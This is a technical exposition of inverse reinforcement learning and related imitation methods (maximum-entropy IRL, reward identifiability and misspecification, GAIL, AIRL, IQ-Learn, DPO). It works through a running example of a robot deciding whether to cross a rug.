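In larger tasks, many different ways of behaving have the same feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as matching the totals permits. If the environment is deterministic, this distribution has a simple form. Writing $f(\tau)$ for the features added up along trajectory $\tau$,

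$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')}$$

A trajectory whose return is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Two trajectories with the same return are equally likely.

The learner picks the weights that make the $n$ demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot f(\tau_i) \;-\; \log Z(w)$$

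Differentiating $\log Z(w)$ gives the feature totals that the model itself expects, so

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[f(\tau)\big]$$

The gradient of $L$ is the expert's feature totals minus the model's expected totals, so a feature's weight goes up when the expert collects more of it than the model predicts. Each update requires solving a planning problem to compute the model's expected totals under the current weights, which dynamic programming can do without listing every trajectory. $L$ is concave, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the model's expected totals equal the expert's, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition.

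With the step cost back at 1, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $p$ is the model's crossing rate minus the expert's. Setting $\theta = p-2$ turns this into the calculation from the cloning example, so on data set B $p$ converges to $2 + \ln 9$, about 4.2. Cloning and IRL fit the same curve to the same data here, but IRL treats the result as the size of a penalty, which the robot can then use in other rooms. On data set A the slope is always positive, so $p$ grows without bound unless something else limits it.

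In an environment with chance events, the exponential formula has a flaw. It makes lucky trajectories more likely, as if the expert could choose to be lucky. Two behavioural models that avoid this are now standard. Under Boltzmann rationality, the expert chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\,\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ is the expert's rationality. Near 0 the expert acts almost at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches optimality. The second model is maximal causal entropy, in which the expert maximises

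$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the expert's choice in each state and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the expert prefers. A Boltzmann-rational expert evaluates each action as though all later choices will be perfect, while a causal-entropy expert allows for randomness in later choices too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who could take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who might miss a connection may sensibly prefer the direct train, and the causal-entropy model roughly captures this. In the rug example there is only one choice, and the models agree when $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

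Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of selecting one. It starts with a prior distribution, uses the Boltzmann model to calculate how likely the demonstrations are under each reward, and multiplies the two to get a posterior distribution. In practice, a sampling algorithm approximates the posterior. Suppose every penalty from 0 to 20 is equally likely beforehand, $\beta = 1$, and the data are ten detours from expert A. A penalty of 2 becomes about a thousand times less likely than a penalty of 20, but a penalty of 10 stays almost exactly as likely as 20. Among large penalties, the posterior therefore has nearly the same shape as the prior. Unlike a single estimate, the posterior measures how uncertain the reward is. In a fixed environment, the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward also has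 the highest expected return under the posterior.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A learner can't infer the scale of the reward if it assumes the expert is optimal, but it can if it assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational with known $\beta$, because such an expert makes fewer mistakes when the differences in return are larger. The Boltzmann model also excludes the zero reward unless the expert acts uniformly at random.

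Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent helpful hints without changing what it ought to do. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

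$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, it is zero if every final state has zero potential. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

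Suppose the detour round the rug passes a corner after two steps. The corner has a potential of 5, every other place has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The reward is now 4 for walking into the corner and −6 for walking out of it. The total for the detour's four steps is still −1 + 4 − 6 − 1 = −4. Someone who saw only this reward might conclude that the robot's owner likes the corner, and the demonstrations couldn't rule that out.

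Redistribution over next states is possible when an action can have several outcomes. Only the average reward affects the expert's decision, so any change that keeps the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big]$$

leaves behaviour alone. Suppose that crossing leaves a stain half the time. A penalty of 10 for every crossing and a penalty of 20 for every stain lead to the same behaviour, although they express different complaints. If the owner buys a rug that stains only one time in ten, the first still costs the robot 10 per crossing on average and the second only 2. Rewards for events that can't happen in the current environment are completely free.

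Using only rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, which ignore the next state, doesn't remove the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping such a reward with an arbitrary potential and then averaging over next states gives another reward of the same form.

### How much each behavioural model leaves open

In the same paper, Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. They use this result to work out exactly what a learner could recover with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

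| Behavioural model | What the expert's policy leaves undetermined | What it reveals in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, $\beta$ known | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximal causal entropy, $\alpha$ known | Potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimality, where the expert uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies, but in general not the ranking of the others |

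The last row allows much more freedom. One can pick any new value for each state, adjust the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve those values, and make every other action fall short by any amount. An optimal expert's behaviour shows which actions are best but not how bad the rest are. If the expert picks only some of several equally good actions, even the full set of optimal policies cannot be recovered. The ranking is guaranteed to be recoverable only when there is one state with two actions, as in the rug robot's decision.

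An expert who makes occasional mistakes is more informative than one who never does, provided that the learner knows how the mistakes arise, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. This helps inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward.

A reward that explains the expert perfectly may still be wrong for a changed environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores changes that preserve the ranking of policies. This distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. For all three models, if the transition probabilities change at all, some rewards that explain the expert perfectly are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect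 what happens next.

A tiny change can do so much damage because the undetermined parts of the reward can be enormous. In the stain example, the learner might settle on a reward of 1,000 for a stain and a penalty of 1,020 for a clean crossing. At a 50% chance of staining, this averages −10, which is the correct value. At 51%, it averages +10.2, and the robot would choose to cross. Discounting can produce the same effect. If the corner on the detour has a potential of −1,000, the reward is −1,001 for entering it and +999 for leaving it. Without discounting, these add up to −2, like any two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward counts for slightly less, and the detour's return falls to about −13.8, which is worse than the return of about −12 for crossing the rug.

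A sensible learner would reject these rewards, but only because it prefers small or simple ones, a preference that $\lambda$ controls in Ng and Russell's algorithm. Skalse and Abate show that the demonstrations alone can't rule them out. Observing the expert in several environments helps, and they cite a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues that shows this for the causal-entropy model.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion while studying how people and firms make decisions over time. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that choices alone don't reveal the decision-maker's utilities. The economist also has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks that affect choices, and the utility of one reference option. Fixing the reference option's utility is one way to choose among rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

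Even so, economists can sometimes predict how behaviour would change without knowing the utilities. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study which predictions the data determine. Suppose that neither the step cost nor the rug penalty is known, that $\beta = 1$, and that someone starts charging expert B an extra 3 points for each crossing. Every pair of costs that explains the nine detours in ten predicts detours in about 99.4% of episodes after the change. The data don't determine the effect of lengthening the detour to 8 steps, because that depends on the step cost, which can't be inferred from them. A robot that only has to handle changes like the extra charge doesn't need the true reward.

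### When the assumed rationality is wrong

So far the learner has known how rational the expert is. On data set B, with the step cost at 1, the Boltzmann model gives

$$\beta\,(p-2) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The data fix only the product of $\beta$ and $p-2$, so every assumption about the expert's rationality leads to a different penalty.

| Assumed rationality $\beta$ | Inferred penalty $p$ | Best route, 4-step detour | Best route, 8-step detour |
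|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | Go round | Cross |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | Go round | Go round |
| 0.275 | 10 | Go round | Go round |

A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ treats the expert as fairly careful, so when the expert crosses the rug one time in ten, it infers that crossing can't be very bad. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ attributes more of the crossings to carelessness and so infers a larger penalty. The two agree in the original room but disagree when the detour grows to 8 steps. Under the true penalty, the first learner's robot then scores −12 per episode when it could have scored −8. More demonstrations in the original room would not reveal the mistake, because both learners already predict the nine-to-one split exactly.

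The error is harmful because the step cost is fixed at 1. Suppose the learner must also infer the step cost $c$, and it sees the expert in another room, where the expert takes a 6-step detour about 84% of the time. This gives two equations, $\beta(p-2c)\approx 2.20$ and $\beta(p-4c)\approx 1.66$. With $\beta = 1$, the step cost is about 0.27 and the penalty is about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, both numbers double. In both cases the penalty is about ten times the step cost, so the robot takes the 8-step detour. When every part of the reward is inferred, a wrong $\beta$ merely rescales the reward, but fixing one part, even at its correct value, puts the whole error into the remaining part.

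### Which other errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate study such errors in general by considering a learner with unlimited data whose behavioural model differs from the process that produced the demonstrations. The learner chooses a reward that explains the data under its own model. They ask when this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, to give the same ranking of all policies.

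The Boltzmann model does best, leading to the right optimal policies for any expert who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. An expert who picks the best route nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random meets this condition. An expert who knows that the rug matters but crosses it six times in ten out of habit does not. From that expert's behavior, a learner using $\beta=1$ would infer a penalty of about 1.6 and conclude that crossing is right even in the original room. If the learner must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about $\beta$.

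The causal-entropy model likewise recovers the correct ranking only if the error is in $\alpha$. The optimality model tolerates no error on either requirement. These guarantees apply only to the environment in which the expert acted, so the rug robot can still fail after the furniture moves.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's later analysis finds that even slight errors in either can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In 2023, they had presumed that small errors would do little harm because the resulting policies ought to be similar. This sensitivity is a problem in practice because researchers tend to choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and a demonstrator's behaviour may not reveal which one he or she was using. People may not even have a single discount factor, since behavioural research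 suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes them better than the exponential form $\gamma^t$.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy will cause only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational expert goes round slightly more than half the time if the penalty is 2.01 and slightly less than half the time if it is 1.99, so almost identical policies can reflect opposite preferences. This is less alarming than the result about discounting, because the proof relies on rewards so small that the expert barely cares what happens. Skalse and Abate suggest that it would be natural to exclude such rewards.

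Researchers can reduce these errors by building better models of human behaviour, and some have added hyperbolic discounting, attitudes to risk or limited planning. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better ones reduced them. But researchers have to know which biases to include. Introducing an interview with Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) said that people don't pursue their goals optimally and that nobody can write down exactly how they fall short. Shah and his colleagues had tried to learn the expert's biases from data along with the goals, but they found significant practical obstacles, and there is an argument that data alone could never be enough.

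### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann study the setting of the "easy goal inference problem" from CeSIA's chapter, in which the learner already knows a person's complete policy. The learner tries to split this policy into a reward $R$ and what they call a planner $f$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits if $f(R)$ equals the observed policy.

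Every reward fits some planner. For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy. A person who always walks round the rug might value the rug, hate it or have no opinion, depending on the planner. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since the learner already knows the whole policy. A learner with no other information can't play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, some possible reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible. (Here they measure regret against the best policy for the reward, not against the expert.)

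None of this is very surprising. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Three absurd explanations of the person who goes round the rug turn out to be very simple:

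- The person cares about nothing and follows a fixed rule to go round.
- The person gets a point for each action that matches the observed policy and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for each such action and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If a planner and reward fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward generates it. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair. Each of the three absurd explanations needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions, so each is at most a small constant longer than the simplest possible explanation. The constant depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest program, but that would require knowing the right answer.

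Simplicity also fails to settle the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward in a sensible pair has no effect on behavior if the planner is also altered to act on the negative of whatever reward it receives. These two changes add only a few instructions. In the rug example, if $\beta$ may be negative, then $\beta = -1$ explains data set B with a penalty of about −0.2. This expert would slightly enjoy crossing the rug and would also save time by doing so, but picks the worse route nine times in ten.

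The remaining step, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A sensible explanation of a person has to quantify how biased each decision is, whereas the absurd ones imply no biases worth describing. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include this. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that they contain information that the behaviour doesn't. And centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple formula for extracting preferences from behaviour.

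These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They show that the sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy itself, and human behaviour is also complex. If brains work by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might be that combination. The absurd explanations would then have to contain the sensible one and would be slightly longer. The proofs don't exclude this possibility.

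A further objection is that the argument would also discredit physics. One can "explain" the history of the universe with no laws and initial conditions that contain all of it, or with a law that lists every event, yet physicists avoid such theories. The natural reply is that physicists mostly want predictions, and the learner in this argument already has perfect ones. Its competing explanations lead to different results only when a robot takes the reward from one of them and optimises it. But physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, so the two cases are less clearly different than this reply suggests.

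Even if the first objection is right, it gives the learner very little to rely on. The usual mathematical version of Occam's razor halves a theory's prior probability for each additional bit in its program. A reversed explanation that is three bits longer would still have an eighth of the sensible one's prior probability, which is a lot for a theory that would lead the learner to do the opposite of what the person wants. A brain also seems unlikely to divide neatly into the planner and reward that people would recognise. Excluding the three absurd explanations by hand wouldn't be enough, because close variants would remain.

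Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as acting reasonably that can't be learned from observation. Every IRL method above already makes some. For example, requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the rug-lover who keeps choosing the wrong route. They add that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share such assumptions, and researchers might be able to find a minimal set. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests looking at the rational structure of human values, which it argues allows a learner to infer some values from others, as well as from behaviour. If that is right, a robot that knows why the owner cares about the rug could infer something about the curtains, which no demonstration has covered.

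## Do adversarial and implicit-reward methods recover a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward and then a policy, while behaviour cloning produces only a policy. Some widely used methods fit neither description. Adversarial methods train a policy on a reward that keeps changing as the policy improves, and other methods produce a policy from which one can calculate an "implicit" reward. In both cases, the reward is useful only if it contains something about the expert that the policy doesn't, so that a robot, for example, could use it to plan after the furniture in a room has been moved.

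### Inferring a reward in order to match the expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from inferring a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL and then running reinforcement learning on it. They let the reward take any value at each state-action pair, instead of restricting it to a weighted sum of features. They write the problem in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In terms of rewards, it is

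$$\max_R\;\min_\pi\;\Big[\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)R(s,a)\;-\;H(\pi)\;-\;\psi(R)\Big]$$

The sum is the expert's expected return minus the policy's. $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, added up over an episode, and $\psi$ is a penalty that limits how closely the reward can fit the data.

Suppose first that there is no penalty. The order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't affect the answer in this kind of problem, so one can fix a policy and then look for the reward that is worst for it. If the policy visits some state-action pair less often than the expert does, raising the reward there increases the expression without limit, as does lowering the reward on a pair it visits too often. The expression stays finite only for a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, and each occupancy measure belongs to just one policy. Inferring a reward and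 then optimising it therefore leads back to the expert's own policy. The rewards act as Lagrange multipliers, the numbers that enforce a constraint, which here is that the policy's visit frequencies match the expert's.

With a penalty, the same steps give a policy that minimises

$$d_\psi(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E}) - H(\pi)$$

where the choice of $\psi$ determines the distance $d_\psi$. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching corresponds to a penalty that excludes every reward except weighted sums of known features with bounded weights. Some penalty is necessary in practice. A finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them.

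### Training against a discriminator

For generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the best possible classifier can tell two distributions apart. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL in this form, as occupancy matching with an entropy bonus. The classifier, or discriminator, is a neural network $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, which makes no difference.) Training repeats three steps:

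1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward.

The learner earns rewards in the states it reaches, so it loses reward when it drifts away from the expert's states, which doesn't happen in cloning. No one has to label the states the learner reaches, but it does need an environment to practise in.

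For a given policy, the best discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

In the rug example, suppose the discriminator's only input is the choice of route, and the data come from expert B, who goes around the rug nine times in ten.

| How often the learner goes round | Reward for going round | Reward for crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
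| 90% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 1.10 |

The reward pushes the learner towards 90% from either side. A learner that protects the rug too often earns more for crossing it than for avoiding it, so the reward corrects the current policy and doesn't measure how bad a crossing is. At 90%, the learner's frequencies match those in the demonstrations, the discriminator outputs one half for both routes, and the reward no longer favours either one.

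The same happens in any task. Once the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's, $D=1/2$ for every state-action pair that the expert visits, so the reward is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for all of them. For pairs that neither the learner nor the expert visits, the training objective doesn't determine the discriminator's output. If the discriminator scored each step instead of each route, a new robot trained on the final reward would earn 0.69 per step and would do best by taking as long as possible.

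For this reason, a footnote in the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not classify GAIL as fully an IRL method. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) calls GAIL's reward a surrogate and notes that it changes throughout training because the policy does.

GAIL works well for learning a policy. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks whose rewards they knew but withheld. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, Reacher. GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning took to train the experts from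 the true reward.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that it would still contain information at convergence. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), it has the form

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The learner's action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ are known, so training only has to fit $f$. The discriminator still ends at one half, but now this means $e^{f}$ equals the expert's action probability, so $f=\log\pi_E$. With data set B, $f$ is −0.11 for going round and −2.30 for crossing. The gap of 2.2 is the same as with maximum-entropy IRL.

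Under the causal-entropy model, $\log\pi_E$ is the expert's advantage function, which measures how good each action is compared with the value of the state. It already includes the consequences of the action in the environment where the expert acted. A robot that optimises it elsewhere will keep choosing what used to be the best action. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

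The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, and $g$ depends only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state and actions have certain outcomes, the expert's advantage is

$$A(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where $V$ is the expert's value including the entropy bonus. The two expressions have the same structure, so it is natural to hope that $g$ will equal $R$ and $h$ will equal $V$. Fu and colleagues prove that they do, up to constants, if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked directly if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains.

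This condition can fail in ordinary environments. A robot on a chessboard that has to move to a neighbouring square at every step alternates between black and white. Adding 5 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 5 from every white one doesn't change its behaviour in a continuing task without discounting, because the changes cancel over each pair of steps. But if someone later lets the robot stand still, it can collect an extra 5 points per step by staying on a black square. A state-only reward can still contain shaping here because the black squares are linked to each other but not to the white ones. The condition would have held if the robot had been able to stand still from the start.

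The leftover constant can also change which choice is best. It is harmless in tasks that never end or always last equally long, but the rug routes have different lengths. Subtracting 5 from the true reward at every step gives −22 for crossing and −24 for going round, so crossing scores higher even though going round is the right choice.

The theorem also assumes that the expert follows the causal-entropy model, that the learner uses the right discount factor, and that training reaches the optimum. The state-only restriction removes most of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found, but only by assuming that the true reward depends on the state alone. That is true of a reward for being off the rug, but generally not of one for moving the motors gently. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward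 could depend on actions.

When the environment did change, restricting the reward to depend only on the state helped a lot. In random 16-state problems, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward, and optimising it produced optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. The unrestricted version did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. Fu and colleagues also trained on a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward crawled forwards and scored 130, while GAIL's old policy scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the learned reward was useful but clearly less effective than the true one.

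Adversarial training tends to fit the reward to the current policy's behavior, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on that reward. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the policy's previous 20 versions.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

AIRL's unrestricted reward turned out to be the logarithm of the expert's policy. One can write down the same kind of reward for any policy, whether or not an expert produced it. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and define

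$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

An agent that maximises reward plus entropy, with equal weight on each, has "soft" values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

and it chooses actions with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$. Try $V=0$ in every state. The first equation becomes $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the second gives

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$$

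which is consistent. With discounting or a finite episode there is only one solution, so this is it. The agent's action probabilities are then $e^{\log\pi(a\mid s)}=\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the original policy.

Every such policy is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, even a policy chosen at random. That reward gives a small loss for each action the policy is likely to take and a large loss for each unlikely one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar reward, in which a person gets a point for each action that matches the observed policy.

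The derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the log-policy reward leads to the same policy in every environment. If the detour round the rug grows to 8 steps, this reward still sends the robot round nine times in ten. Under the reward that maximum-entropy IRL inferred, with a step cost of 1 and a rug penalty of 4.2, a soft-optimal robot would cross the rug about 86% of the time. Copying happens to be better here because the true penalty is 10, but the robot would take the detour just as often if it were 80 steps long.

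This reward isn't always meaningless. If the expert really is soft-optimal for a true reward $R$, rearranging the equations gives

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

which is the true reward with shaping added. A perfect clone of such an expert contains everything that causal-entropy IRL could learn about an unrestricted reward from the same environment. To get more from IRL, a researcher has to add something that excludes the log-policy reward, such as a limited set of features, a state-only form or observations of the expert elsewhere.

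### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid training a reward and a policy against each other by learning only the function $Q$. They start from Ho and Ermon's max–min problem. For any given $Q$, the soft-optimal policy is $e^{Q-V}$, so the inner minimisation is already solved, and only a maximisation over $Q$ remains. Afterwards, they calculate the reward as

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

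This is the log-policy reward with shaping again. Changing $V$ changes the reward but not the policy, so the penalty $\psi$ has to determine which $V$ the method selects.

For a broad family of distances, the reward that IQ-Learn selects depends only on the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. If the two matched exactly, the reward would be constant, as in GAIL. The entropy bonus prevents this by making the learner slightly more random than the expert. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on entropy, and let the distance be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's frequencies from the expert's, so the reward is $\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$. On data set B with $\alpha=1$, the learner goes round only 75% of the time, and the rewards for the two routes differ by 1.10. With $\alpha=0.01$, it goes round 89.8% of the time and the difference is 0.02. Dividing that difference by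 $\alpha$ gives about 2.2 again, so the reward keeps its shape until $\alpha$ reaches zero, where the imitation is perfect and the difference disappears. Ho and Ermon set this weight to zero for GAIL on every task except Reacher.

With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on a simulated humanoid (5,227 points against 5,313), while GAIL scored 233. Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn's rewards with the true ones and found correlations of 0.99 on the one-legged Hopper robot, 0.86 on a running task and 0.67 on the video game Pong. GAIL's reward had a correlation of 0.90 on Hopper, so a discriminator in a real training run can retain much information about the true reward, even though an ideal discriminator ends up constant.

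The Hopper figures compare total rewards per episode, which is a poor test of whether a reward can be reused. Shaping cancels over an episode except for terms at the start and end, so a heavily shaped reward can have nearly perfect totals and still fail when the dynamics change. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and can't simply be transferred.

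### Direct preference optimisation

Language-model developers often train on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then optimises it while keeping the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete answer and $\alpha$ the weight on staying close to the reference. The best policy is

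$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\alpha}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

The first term, the implicit reward, is the log-policy reward measured relative to a reference model. One can calculate it for any policy that gives some probability to the same answers as the reference, so its existence is no more informative than before, and the information comes from the human comparisons.

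Direct preference optimisation (DPO) assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))})$. This depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Training adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict the recorded preferences. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time, so its reward is higher by $\log 4\approx 1.39$. If the reference model finds the answers equally likely and $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy gives the first answer 16 times as often as the second, or about 94% of the time, whereas a policy cloned from the preferred answers would give it 80% of the time. Anyone with both the DPO policy and the reference model can recover the reward difference as $0.5\times\log 16\approx 1.39$.

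DPO therefore does infer a reward if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The comparisons determine the reward only up to an added arbitrary function of the prompt. This function doesn't affect which answer to give, but because it is unknown, the scores of answers to different prompts aren't comparable.

A language model always adds each new token to the existing text, so the main test of transfer is a new kind of prompt. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's summaries better than the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the standard procedure. This is evidence about the policy, but they didn't test whether the implicit reward could train a new policy.

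### Is supervised fine-tuning a form of IRL?

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024), a set of preliminary notes, derives the usual fine-tuning objective by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' distribution of complete answers to the model's. The derivation is correct, but this is the trajectory matching that behaviour cloning with the log loss already does, and it doesn't produce a reward.

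Taking the logarithm of the fine-tuned policy gives a reward, but the same step would turn every other way of training a language model into IRL, so it can't support a special claim about fine-tuning. The resulting reward represents the demonstrators' aims only if they were soft-optimal. In that case, the log-probability of a whole answer would equal its reward minus a constant for the prompt, so more common answers would always be better. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. If half of the demonstrators repeat it and half give one standard correct answer, the two answers get the same log-policy reward.

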